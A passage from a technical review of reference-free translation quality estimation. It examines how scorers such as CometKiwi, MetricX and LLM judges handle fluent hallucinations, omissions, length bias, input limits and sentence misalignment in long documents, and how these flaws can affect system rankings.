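With standard training, removing the source didn't hurt the English-German predictions. For Romanian into English, the standard model reached a correlation of 0.85 with both texts, and removing either the source or the translation clearly lowered it. The Romanian data contain many fluent but unfaithful translations and hallucinations, so a model trained on them gained more from comparing the two texts. The bias therefore depends heavily on the training examples.

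Quality estimation also depends on the human raters. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, checked 1,000 test translations and found 145 that were fluent but didn't preserve the meaning. The rating instructions capped such translations at 70 points, but raters had scored more than half of the 145 higher. A model that learns from these ratings learns to reward fluent mistranslations, however well it compares the source with the translation.

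The most successful remedy was a second training task. The researchers shuffled translated sentences from Wikipedia so that half of the pairs no longer matched, and the model had to recognise the mismatches, which it could not do without using both texts. Correlations stayed about the same when the model was given both texts, but fell sharply when it was given only the translation. The English-German model's correlation on the Romanian data, which it had not seen in training, also rose from 0.38 to 0.56.

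Penalising the model directly for relying on the translation worked less well, especially for German. Fluency is part of translation quality, so a scorer that ignores it predicts quality less accurately.

### Every translation with the wrong source

In *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) sorted the MLQE-PE test pairs by their human ratings and swapped the sources of neighbouring pairs, so that every translation kept its rating but had an unrelated source. The correlation between the quality estimation model's scores and the human ratings rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for English-German and from 0.43 to 0.45 for English-Chinese. If the scores had depended only on agreement in meaning between source and translation, the correlation should have largely disappeared.

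The researchers attribute this to pairs with similar ratings also being similar in fluency and complexity, so the swap barely changes either. In a second test, they replaced every machine translation with a human-corrected version but kept the old ratings. The scores still correlated strongly with those ratings, even though all the translations were now good. The model had evidently learned that complicated sentences tend to be translated poorly.

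But a correlation shows only the order of the scores, not their level. If the model had taken 30 points off every mismatched pair, the correlation would be the same. The swap therefore shows that fluency and complexity largely determined the order among mismatched pairs, but not whether these pairs scored as high as correct ones. The same limit applies to the tests in which Behnke and colleagues removed the source.

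To reduce the bias, Huang and colleagues damaged human translations, had a language model repair them into fluent text that no longer fully matched the source, and trained the estimator to tell the repaired versions from the originals. The estimator's correlation with human ratings, averaged over seven language pairs, rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The correlation on the swapped English-German pairs fell from 0.49 to 0.32, a clear reduction in the bias, but it hardly changed for English-Chinese.

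### What later training changed

These results are dated, since MonoTransQuest used a small encoder and only 7,000 training examples per language pair. CometKiwi's initial training was much broader, but its later training included MLQE-PE, so it also learned from the raters who had scored fluent mistakes too generously.

To address the problem, MetricX's developers added a small share of synthetic examples to the training data in both stages. Some pair a source with a fluent but unrelated sentence, and others represent under-translation, over-translation or missing punctuation. Many have the worst possible score, 25. The training data therefore includes fluent sentences with very bad scores, which the model can predict only by using the source. Behnke and colleagues got their best results from a similar idea, mismatched pairs.

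None of the published types of synthetic example is an otherwise good translation with one invented sentence. In a long document, that failure is more likely than text on a completely different subject, which is easier to recognise because almost every word is evidence of the mismatch. According to the page for Google's *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, the released models were also trained on perfect translations of several sentences. Google added these to reduce a bias against long translations, and they don't teach the models to find invented content.

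### One error in a correct Greek sentence

A more direct test keeps the source fixed and adds an error to a good translation. Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) argued for such tests in *Pushing the Right Buttons* and found that estimators that correlated highly with human ratings could still miss certain errors of meaning.

Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the 2022 CometKiwi model for *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*. Two translation experts started from English sentences with professional Greek translations and made 1,850 faulty versions, each with one deliberate error. They also checked that the faulty Greek still read naturally. CometKiwi passed an item if the correct translation y⁺ scored higher than the faulty one y⁻:

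q(x, y⁺) > q(x, y⁻)

The researchers compared it with five general-purpose embedding models, which convert each sentence into a vector separately and measure how similar the vectors are. The table shows seven of the 15 error types.

| Error in the Greek | Items | CometKiwi, correct version higher | CometKiwi, average difference | Embedding models, correct version higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 150 | 100% | 0.110 | 91–97% |
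| Added complete statement | 150 | 98.67% | 0.064 | 85–100% |
| Omission | 150 | 99.33% | 0.120 | 81–93% |
| Wrong name | 150 | 98.67% | 0.113 | 93–99% |
| Wrong number | 150 | 89.33% | 0.015 | 97–99% |
| Wrong tense or aspect | 150 | 82.67% | 0.011 | 47–71% |
| Wrong date or time | 75 | 72.00% | 0.003 | 93–100% |

Kalogeros and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for an added complete statement, but here it covers both kinds of addition. CometKiwi failed on only two of these 300 items. A score that measured only fluency could hardly have done so well, because the experts kept the faulty sentences natural and a plausible extra detail doesn't make a sentence less fluent.

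The test would be even more convincing with a comparison run that left out the English, because some errors can be visible in the Greek alone, such as a role reversal that has a patient operating on a surgeon. Also, 150 successes out of 150 don't prove that CometKiwi never fails. A scorer with a true failure rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048).

Dates were CometKiwi's weakest category. It chose correctly in 54 of 75 cases, where guessing would give 37 or 38, and the average difference in score was almost zero. All five embedding models did much better on both dates and numbers, although none of them was made for judging translations. Joint encoding lets CometKiwi compare every detail, but it evidently hasn't learned to give a changed date much weight, possibly because such errors are too rare in rated translations or because raters often overlook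 them.

### Translating novels back again

In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) use the same CometKiwi model as a measure of faithfulness. They studied 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 source languages. The English versions came from human translators, Google Translate and the 4-billion-parameter version of TranslateGemma, a Google translation model.

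CometKiwi's scores were checked by translating TranslateGemma's English output back into the source language and using an embedding model to compare the result with the original paragraph. Statements invented in the English usually remain in the back-translation, and omitted content is missing from it, so both errors make the two texts less similar. The scores correlated strongly with this similarity, which suggests that they reflect agreement with the source.

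The check is indirect, though. A difficult paragraph may get a clumsy English translation, which may then be hard to translate back. Both scores would then fall together even if CometKiwi's score reflected only the clumsiness. Round-trip translation also introduces errors, and one invented detail may barely change the vector of a whole paragraph.

Griebel and Underwood also measured fluency without using the source. They replaced every word in each paragraph with a grammatical label, such as noun or verb, and trained a classifier to distinguish translations from novels originally written in English. The more a translation resembled the English novels, the more fluent they considered it. After they controlled for paragraph length, the overall correlation between this measure and CometKiwi's scores was slightly negative (−0.08), though the two should rise together if CometKiwi mainly measured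 this kind of fluency. The correlation was −0.08 for the human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and 0.01 for TranslateGemma.

That is evidence against the simplest version of the fluency objection, but the classifier measured only grammatical patterns, which it learned from novels published between 1800 and 1930. A modern translation can be fluent without following those patterns. Griebel and Underwood also suggest that CometKiwi may partly reward translations for staying close to the structure of the source. If so, it could score a free but accurate literary translation lower than a literal one, which would be a different fault from rewarding fluent inventions.

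### How both results can be true

A scorer can prefer the correct sentence almost every time and still give fluency too much weight. Suppose, as a simplification, that its score is

q = 0.7 × F + 0.3 × M

where F is fluency and M is the match with the source, both between 0 and 1. A fluent and faithful translation scores 1.00. With an invented detail that lowers M to 0.6, the same translation scores 0.88. The scorer passes a test like the Greek one, because fluency is the same in both versions and only the match differs. It would pass with any positive weight on M, however small.

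A stilted but faithful translation, with an F of 0.7 and an M of 1, scores 0.79, which is lower than the fluent translation that contains the invention. Real scorers are not simple sums, and these studies don't show how much weight current scorers give the source. But the example shows why a scorer that does well on pairs of nearly identical sentences won't necessarily compare two different translations fairly.

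In practice, an evaluator seldom has an otherwise identical translation without the error to compare against. A score of 0.80 might mean a good translation of a difficult sentence, or an excellent translation that would have scored 0.86 without an added statement. In Kim and Kim's post-editing study, the outputs with copied statements likewise had COMET scores not far below the average.

### Inventions that quality estimation catches and misses

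For single sentences, at least from English into Greek, CometKiwi nearly always scores a translation with an added fact or statement lower than an otherwise identical one without it. MetricX's training also prepares it well to detect fluent output on an unrelated subject. These scorers therefore measure more than fluency.

Quality estimation is much less reliable when a translation replaces one specific detail with another. If the German notice wrongly says that the bridge reopens in March, CometKiwi may score it almost the same as a correct translation. Such a mistranslation can harm a reader as much as an invented sentence can.

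The best evidence so far for LLM judges is their high agreement with linguists on the known invented additions in HalloMTBench. They probably agree less in ordinary use, because HalloMTBench excludes inventions that most of the judges missed.

Very small inventions remain the hardest to assess. The Greek experts' deliberate additions were clear enough that both experts agreed each one was an error. A language model's additions can be subtler, such as adding "breathtaking" to the description of a view or replacing "its" with "North Korea's". Human annotators often disagree about such cases, so the ratings used to train scorers are inconsistent for the inventions that are easiest to miss.

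## Why quality estimation checks the source less well in long texts

CometKiwi almost always lowers its score when someone adds a statement to a single translated sentence. In a document of several pages, the same statement may lie beyond the scorer's input limit or make up too small a share of the text to affect the score. Most learned metrics also had little training on long passages. Scoring a document sentence by sentence avoids these problems, but only if the software matches each source sentence with its translation.

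### Text beyond the input limit

CometKiwi joins the source and translation into one sequence, so the two must share its limit of 512 tokens. The older COMET-QE allows 512 tokens for each text, according to *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025). For MetricX-24, Wang and colleagues, who developed the SEGALE scoring method, give a limit of 1,536 tokens for all texts together, but *Penalizing Length* gives 512 for the reference-free version.

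The average news article at WMT25 was 640 words long. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, such an article and an equally long translation come to about 1,660 tokens, so CometKiwi could process less than a third of them.

Which part is missing depends on the software. If the source and the translation have 400 tokens each and the software cuts the joined sequence after 512, the first text stays whole and the second keeps only 112 tokens. When the source comes second, the scorer has just over a quarter of it, so for most of the translation it can judge only fluency. If the translation comes second, invented content in its last two thirds doesn't affect the score. Other software trims both texts to 256 tokens, which keeps them roughly parallel but leaves everything after that point unscored.

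Even short passages can exceed the limit. Raunak, Post and Kocmi (2023), in *SLIDE*, counted how many blocks of consecutive sentences were too long for CometKiwi together with their translations:

| Sentences per block | English-German | English-Russian | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 38.3% | 38.3% | 64.1% |

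LLM judges have much larger context windows and can usually process a whole article or chapter.

### One invented sentence among many

A scorer that receives the whole text can still give one sentence very little weight. If a document's score behaves like an average over its n sentences, an error that costs d points in its own sentence lowers the document's score by

d / n

In the Greek test by Kalogeros and colleagues, CometKiwi's scores for the correct and faulty versions differed by a median of 0.044 across all error types, on a scale from 0 to 1. One such error would lower the score of a ten-sentence document by 0.0044 and that of a 200-sentence document by 0.0002. A completely invented sentence would presumably lower the score more, but that drop is also divided by the number of sentences. Slightly better wording elsewhere in the document can offset such a small drop.

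Wang and colleagues tested whether MetricX-24 detects missing and surplus sentences when it scores a document as one text. They used WMT 2024 translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, excluding cases in which source and translation together exceeded 1,024 tokens. To imitate omission, they removed one or two sentences from the translation. To imitate invention, they removed sentences from the source and the reference instead, so that some of the translation had no counterpart. This test is demanding because the surplus sentences are real translations of the removed text and fit their surroundings, so fluency doesn't reveal the error.

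The researchers then compared the scores with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Both MetricX-24 and its reference-free version had limited sensitivity to the missing and surplus sentences, so the researchers concluded that scoring joined sentences doesn't reliably detect either problem.

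The measure is indirect because τ describes the order of the scores, not how much a missing sentence lowers them. The researchers also stopped at two removed sentences because too few documents were long enough to lose more. If the 512-token limit in *Penalizing Length* is correct, some of the inputs were too long after all, so the test may not separate the effects of dilution and truncation.

### Correct text that lowers the score

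For *Penalizing Length*, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether scores stay the same when a good translation gets longer. They used professionally revised translations from English into ten languages from WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test set. They built five passages from each document. The first contained only the opening segment, and each later passage added the next segment. No passage exceeded 500 tokens.

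The researchers treated these translations as free of errors, so an unbiased scorer should have given all five passages about the same score. Instead, all six scorers gave the five-segment passages lower average scores than the single segments in every language. The table shows the range of the drops across languages, on a 0–100 scale.

| Scorer | Drop from one segment to five |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 4.0–8.0 |
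| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 |
| AutoMQM with Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5–9.3 |
| AutoMQM with Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 |

On this scale, a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20. Adding four correct segments therefore lowers the MetricX score by as much as one or two minor errors would. The score fell for about 80% of the 472 documents.

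Some of the drop may be justified, because even revised translations are rarely perfect. One minor error somewhere in the four additional segments would explain 4 points, and the human translations into Korean at WMT25 lost an average of 7.6 points on this scale. The researchers argue that the drops are too large to come from small flaws adding up, but this argument is more convincing for a drop of 13.5 points than for one of 1.5.

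MetricX's training data provide better evidence of a bias. Longer texts are less likely to have a perfect human score, as expected when penalties add up. If 70% of single segments are perfect, independently of each other, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of five-segment passages are. A model trained on such data can learn to predict errors from length alone. Google added perfect translations of several sentences to MetricX-24's training data, but they evidently weren't enough to prevent this.

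To test the explanation, the researchers trained a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length,

density = error score / length

and multiplied the prediction by the length afterwards. This made the scores more stable for passages of more than three segments. It didn't improve the comparison of systems, however. On texts of up to 2,000 tokens, agreement with human comparisons was 84.7% for the new version and 85.9% for the usual one. A penalty for a long source affects every system that translates it, so much of the penalty cancels out in a ranking.

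The researchers also inserted one error into the first segment of each passage. When the error was major, MetricX's score changed less as correct text followed. They take this to mean that a serious error outweighs the effect of length. It may also be that the correct text dilutes the error, which raises the score, while the added length lowers it, so the two effects offset each other.

### Shorter and longer versions of the same text

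How scorers treat shorter and longer translations of the same source matters more for rankings. In a further experiment, *Penalizing Length* used a language model to rephrase human translations of 200 to 500 tokens and selected pairs with similar reference-based scores. Two professional annotators then compared each pair without being told which version was shorter. The test kept the 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal in quality. An unbiased scorer would give the shorter version the higher score half the time.

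| Scorer | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Shorter version scored higher, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM with Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM with Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics (the first three rows) tended to favour shorter versions, though CometKiwi was almost neutral for translations from English. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured longer ones, and the two small LLM judges were close to neutral. Larger MetricX models were no less biased than smaller ones. Values for individual languages vary widely, from 41.8% to 75.7% for CometKiwi, but each is based on about 65 to 110 pairs, so chance can easily shift it by five points.

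None of these pairs was meant to contain an omission or an invention, so the effect of length bias on those errors has to be inferred. Omissions shorten a translation and inventions lengthen it, so a scorer that favours short versions would penalise omissions too little and inventions too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash would do the opposite, and could score a translation too highly when it adds a protest to the bridge notice or repeats a paragraph. In both cases, the scorer may still detect the error, and the bias would only make the penalty smaller or larger.

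The tendency to score shorter translations higher could be stronger for large omissions. For translations from Japanese into English, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 61% of pairs whose lengths differed by up to 20 tokens, and in 86% of those that differed by 20 to 40. But the second group had only 14 pairs, and a missing paragraph would create a larger difference than almost any in this test.

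### Judges that list fewer errors

An LLM judge can miss errors in a translation even when the whole document fits in its context window. *Same evaluation, more tokens* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges of translations from WMT 2024. The judges received the same material as single segments, as documents and in groups of five documents, with average lengths of 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. They listed fewer errors for the same amount of text as the input got longer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became less accurate at ranking systems.

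Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed about 300 tokens of errors when it received some documents whole, but about 1,000 tokens in total when it received them segment by segment. A likely reason is that chat models rarely write long replies. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens. If a judge stops after a handful of errors, a translation with twenty errors can look about as good as one with eight.

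Scoring a translation by counting its errors also makes it hard to penalise a long invention enough. Mrozinski and colleagues tested a judge that lists major and minor errors, and found that a nonsensical translation might receive only one major error while a flawed but understandable one received several. An invented page could likewise count as a single addition. They added a "critical" category with a much higher penalty, which generally helped, but the judge still chose worse translations than a judge that simply gave a score from 0 to 100.

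*Same evaluation, more tokens* tests several remedies. Showing the judge sample evaluations of similar length, or asking it for an overall score as well as the errors, barely helped. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human evaluations of texts of different lengths largely solved the problem. So did focus sentence prompting, which gives the judge the full source and translation but asks about only one sentence of the translation at a time.

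For the bridge notice, the judge would receive a prompt containing all the English and German text and an instruction to find errors in one German sentence, such as the one about the protest. The judge can search the whole source for a protest and find none. It can also check whether *Sie* is the right pronoun for the bridge. A 200-sentence document needs 200 prompts, though software can reuse most of the computation.

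The method seems well suited to detecting invented sentences because each one gets its own prompt. But the test translations came from segment-level data, so the results don't show how well it detects content invented when a model translates a whole document in one pass. The paper acknowledges that the method can't penalise the omission of a whole sentence. If the German notice leaves out the sentence about the crack, no prompt covers it. The judge in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* used this scheme, so its preference for whole-document translations provides little evidence about whether they omit sentences.

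Another experiment is more favourable to judging a document all at once. In *NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) joined segments from WMT 2023 into documents and summed their MQM penalties. They compared Qwen3-14B, which received each document whole, with MetricX-24, which scored matched sentences. The table shows Kendall's τ between each model's scores and the human document scores.

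| Language pair | Qwen3-14B, whole document | MetricX-24, matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.429 | 0.328 |
| Hebrew-English | 0.346 | 0.233 |
| Chinese-English | 0.460 | 0.285 |

The documents were short, with English sources averaging about 1,000 characters, or less than 200 words. Their segments were also translated separately, and Yan and colleagues point out that translations of whole documents can have different errors, such as omissions and additions. The judge's penalties were sums, like the human scores, while MetricX's scores were averages. This may have given the judge an advantage where documents differed in length.

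### Windows of a few sentences

Scoring short blocks is a compromise between scoring single sentences and scoring whole documents. Raunak and colleagues slide a window of w sentences over the source and the translation, moving it forward s sentences at a time. CometKiwi scores each block as if it were one sentence, and the document's score is the average of the block scores. With w = 3 and s = 1, a ten-sentence document has eight blocks, and most of its sentences appear in three of them.

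They tested how often the scores ranked two systems in the same order as the MQM ratings from WMT 2022. When scoring single sentences, CometKiwi matched the ratings for 77.0% of the pairs. With blocks of six sentences, this rose to 84.3%, slightly above the 83.9% of COMET-22, which uses a human reference. Accuracy fell when the blocks became too long, perhaps partly because of truncation, since many blocks of eight or more sentences exceed the 512-token limit.

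Context probably helps because some sentences, such as those with ambiguous pronouns, are impossible to judge alone. *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (2022) reports that giving COMET-QE document context significantly improved its results on tests of pronouns and ambiguous words. Raunak and colleagues found no such benefit from using sliding windows with COMET-QE. They suggest that COMET-QE can't use detailed source context because it encodes the source and the translation separately.

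Mrozinski and colleagues used quality estimation to choose the best of 32 candidate translations between English and Japanese, then scored the chosen translations with BLEURT, a learned metric that uses a reference. Choosing with CometKiwi over sliding windows raised the BLEURT score by 5.09 points on average, but by only 2.34 for texts of 512 to 1,024 source tokens. For an LLM judge, the gain fell from 4.30 to 1.40. BLEURT itself has a 512-token limit, so its scores may not reflect some of the improvement in the longest texts.

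These results concern overall quality, while *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested specific changes, including missing and repeated sentences. It used translations from English into French, Spanish and German by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Aya 23, with an average of 11.3 sentences per document. The researchers removed or repeated about a fifth of the sentences and scored both versions with windows of one, three, six and nine sentences. A metric passed if it scored the unaltered translation higher.

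When scoring one sentence at a time, nearly all the metrics detected the missing sentences in 90 to 100% of the documents. Accuracy fell as the windows grew. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge run here on the small GPT-4o-mini, detected them in about 90% of documents with single sentences, 93% with windows of three and 75% with windows of nine. Dahan and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, because the surrounding sentences in each window are correct. But averaging alone would shrink the difference between the two versions without reversing it. The judge must also have missed some errors in the longer windows, or given both versions the same total penalty.

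Repeated sentences are the closest available test of invented content. When the reference-free MetricX-24 scored single sentences, it gave a higher score to the original translation than to the version with repetition in less than half of the documents. For Aya 23's French translations, its accuracy was 40% with single sentences and 81% with windows of three. Its tendency to favour shorter versions would suggest the opposite result, so that tendency is a poor guide to how it treats a particular error.

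The researchers attribute the doubled sentence's better score to MetricX's failure to separate length from the severity of errors. The cause remains unclear, however, because longer text usually made MetricX's scores worse. On unchanged translations, its average penalty rose from 2.05 with single sentences to 5.10 with windows of nine.

Quality estimation can also react to changes that don't affect meaning. Dahan and colleagues split sentences in two at a comma, which leaves the meaning intact. CometKiwi scored the unsplit version higher in 68% of documents when it scored one sentence at a time, and in 85% when it scored windows of nine. They recommend windows of about three sentences, long enough to provide some context but short enough to limit dilution. They did not test invented sentences with no support in the source.

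### When sentence counts differ

Sentence-by-sentence scoring and sliding windows both require matching each source sentence to its translation, but whole-document translations often don't preserve sentence boundaries. Mrozinski and colleagues paired the sentences in order and, if one text had fewer, repeated its last sentence until the numbers matched. If the German notice has a sentence about a protest after the first one, the pairs are as follows.

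| English sentence | German sentence |
|---|---|
| Closure on Monday | Closure on Monday |
| Crack | Protest |
| Reopening in May | Crack |
| Reopening in May (repeated) | Reopening in May |

One invented sentence has produced two bad pairs, even though the crack is translated correctly. An extra sentence after sentence k of an n-sentence source produces n − k bad pairs, except at the very end, where it produces one because it is paired with the repeated final source sentence. In a document of 200 sentences, an invention after the tenth therefore produces 190 bad pairs, while one at the end produces a single bad pair. The penalty depends mainly on where the invention occurs.

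Broken pairs also help explain why the metrics in *MetaDocEval* detected missing sentences so well with one-sentence windows. As Dahan and colleagues point out, removing a sentence leaves the metric comparing sentences that are not translations of each other. These mismatches then lower the score along with the missing content. A three-sentence window still contains some of the right translations when they have shifted by one position.

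Despite the token limit, Mrozinski and colleagues got better results when CometKiwi scored whole texts than when it scored sentences paired in this way. With 32 candidates, the difference was 1.0 BLEURT points for two of their translation models and 0.7 for the third, which preserves sentence boundaries. Their texts averaged only 4.3 sentences, and pairing errors can spread further in longer texts.

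Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the sentences from translations and measured how bad pairing affected the reference-free MetricX-24. With the correct pairs, its scores correlated with human ratings at τ = 0.283. With pairs from mwerSegmenter, an older program that left only 2.1% of sentences unpaired, the correlation was τ = 0.144.

Pairing sentences in order can penalize a faithful translation just as heavily. If a translator merges two short sentences near the beginning of a document, every later sentence moves up by one, as it would after an omission. The score can then fall sharply even though the translation omits and adds nothing.

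## How a hallucinating system can be ranked first

Scoring errors do the most damage to a ranking when they favour one kind of system over another. A reference-free score could place a system that invents content above a more faithful one under three conditions:

1. One system writes more fluently than the other but invents or omits more.
2. The score rises more for the better writing than it falls for the lost faithfulness.
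3. The ranking depends only on the average score, with no separate check of source coverage.

If all three conditions hold for the same two systems, the less faithful one ranks higher. The open question is how often real systems and scores meet these conditions.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are made up. System A writes very well but adds content, so its fluency is 95 and its faithfulness 60. System B is clumsier but stays close to the source, with a fluency of 80 and a faithfulness of 95. If the score gives faithfulness a weight of a and fluency the remaining 1 − a, the two systems score

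A: 95 × (1 − a) + 60 × a = 95 − 35a

B: 80 × (1 − a) + 95 × a = 80 + 15a

A wins whenever a is below 0.3.

| Weight on faithfulness | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.7 | 70.5 | 90.5 |

More generally, if A leads by f points in fluency and trails by m points in faithfulness, it wins when

a < f / (f + m)

The less often A invents content, the smaller m becomes and the more weight faithfulness needs to keep A from winning. If A's faithfulness were 90 instead of 60, m would be 5 and A would win at any faithfulness weight below 0.75. Some clients might agree with that ranking, because A would be nearly as faithful and much more pleasant to read, but in a contract a single invented clause could outweigh that advantage.

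The relative weight of adequacy (faithfulness) and fluency is rarely known, but Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere fixed it at 0.5. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate the two separately, without a reference, and averaged the ratings. At that weight, B beats A by ten points, but only if the judge detects the inventions. If its ratings reflected less than 15 points of the 35-point gap in adequacy, A would win.

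No one sets such a weight for CometKiwi or MetricX. It results from training and probably varies from text to text.

### Are the more fluent systems less faithful?

Stronger translation models usually write better and also make fewer errors of meaning, which is an objection to the first condition. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that the two stop improving together near the limit of what is possible.

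They define a system's inaccuracy as the average distance Δ between its translations and the source, a reference or both. Naturalness doesn't involve the source at all. It depends on how closely the system's whole output, taken together, resembles ordinary text in the target language, with D as the distance between the two distributions. A system that ignored its input and printed random German newspaper sentences would be perfectly natural and useless. The best accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N is

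A(N) = max (−Δ), subject to −D ≥ N

Flamich and colleagues prove that this function never rises as N increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. They also prove that it is concave if D is convex in the system's output distribution. If we choose at random between two systems for each text, the mixture's accuracy is the average of theirs, and its distance from ordinary text is at most the average of theirs. Because the function is concave, each further equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

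These two properties alone would allow a flat curve with no trade-off. The claim that a trade-off nearly always exists also depends on the argument that the most accurate translations will almost never have exactly the same distribution as text written in the target language. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps that information but sounds odd.

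The theorem describes the best possible systems, so it doesn't imply that a particular fluent system is less faithful than a particular clumsy one. A system well below the curve can become more fluent and more faithful at the same time. The theorem also isn't specifically about hallucination.

To approximate the curve, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT 2024 test set. They measured accuracy by comparison with human references, and naturalness by the probability a small language model assigned to the German. Choosing the best candidate at many weightings of accuracy and naturalness produced a falling, concave curve, and all the real systems lay below it.

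Human MQM ratings of those systems are more relevant to rankings. Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, more fluent systems tended to be less adequate, most clearly from English into German and from Japanese into Chinese. The refinement study found a similar pattern, with better overall ratings but lower accuracy for three of four models. The first condition is therefore plausible for strong systems. However, lower adequacy can come from mistranslations as well as inventions, and neither study counted inventions in long documents.

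### Does the score favour fluency?

The same WMT 2024 data contain a strong counterexample to the second condition. A system from the company Unbabel dominated the automatic rankings, but human raters preferred others. Flamich and colleagues describe it as clearly optimised for COMET, and found that its adequacy was quite strong and its weakness was fluency. The inflated automatic scores therefore went to a faithful but less fluent system, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts.

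In their framework, the researchers count reference-free scores as measures of accuracy because these scores compare the translation with the source. They acknowledge that learned metrics also depend strongly on fluency, so it is unclear whether developers who optimise for one are improving accuracy or fluency.

Some LLM judges may also favour translations that follow the source closely. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* offers two explanations for how its judge ranked the human translations. The judge may reward polished text over first drafts, or it may penalise the freer choices of people who translate from scratch but not translations that keep the source's structure, as corrected machine translations do. If the second explanation is right, a system that invents content could lose points for straying from the source, even where the judge does not detect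 the invention.

Scores may also fail to distinguish between good systems. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 paragraphs by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations. The translations averaged 95.2 out of 100 for a philosophical work and 79.9 for a book of drug recipes, where two passages full of rare terms caused catastrophic failures.

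Seven automatic metrics, including COMET and BLEURT, agreed moderately with the specialists' judgments where quality varied widely, but none could distinguish between translations that were all good. Zainaldin and colleagues cite earlier work for the possibility that learned metrics reward fluent hallucinations, but they don't test it. Although all seven metrics used reference translations, the result suggests that the ranking of several strong systems can depend on small biases in the metric, and a bias toward fluent writing could be one of them.

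### What averaging hides

As the earlier example of one invented segment in 100 showed, averaging can put the less faithful system first even if the score catches every invention. Suppose A scores g points higher than B on ordinary segments but loses L points on each segment that it invents. If r is the share of invented segments, A has the higher average when

r < g / L

If A leads by 2 points and loses 90 per invented segment, it can invent 2.2% of its segments and still win. The two English chapters at WMT25 had 85 segments, so one completely invented segment would lower the average score by about 1.1 points. Slightly better style in the other 84 could make up for that, and then the second condition isn't needed.

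One possible reply is to include coverage in the average, as Wang and colleagues do in SEGALE. They give unmatched sentences the worst possible score, which makes L as large as possible. The formula stays the same, and a system with very few unmatched sentences can still rank first because of its style.

Human evaluation also usually scores a document as the mean of its segment scores, even when raters see the full document, as Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. To test whether the surrounding text affects the result, they built mixed documents from English news, social media and fiction translated into Korean. Each segment kept its place, but neighbouring segments came from different systems.

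Ten professional translators rated 3,070 translations by nine systems and a human. They rated each translation as an isolated segment, in its own document, and in a document that mixed segments from different translators. The mixed documents had a slightly higher mean score (86.93) than the coherent ones (86.11), and isolated segments had the lowest (85.56). But when raters saw both versions of a passage and had to say which one came from a single translator, 87.3% of their answers were correct.

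All 14 automatic scores, including reference-free versions of CometKiwi and MetricX, gave the systems the same ranking on coherent documents as on mixed ones. This is unsurprising for scores computed one segment at a time, but more informative for those computed on longer passages. The document version of reference-free MetricX-24 showed the largest difference, rating the mixed documents better. Kim and colleagues conclude that the protocol has no place to record a fault that exists only between segments.

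The mixed documents were complete, so the experiment doesn't test coverage. An omitted or invented sentence usually changes at least one segment, and raters can mark it there. But the results give reason to doubt that a score measures the whole document just because the rater or metric received all of it.

### No complete case on whole documents

No published comparison seems to show a reference-free score ranking one system above another on whole documents when human annotation shows that the higher-ranked one hallucinated more. The closest case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led AutoRank, the automatic ranking at WMT25, but not the human ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because the system was trained on scores related to those in AutoRank, which doesn't imply that it hallucinated. It was still in the top group of the size-limited category for ten language pairs. AutoRank also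 combined reference-free scores with reference-based ones.

The averaging is ordinary practice, and its effect is simple arithmetic. There is evidence of a trade-off between fluency and adequacy among the best WMT 2024 systems. It is much less certain that scores favour fluency when they are used to compare finished systems, since the Unbabel case suggests the opposite. It is also an inference that all three conditions hold for the same two systems on whole documents.

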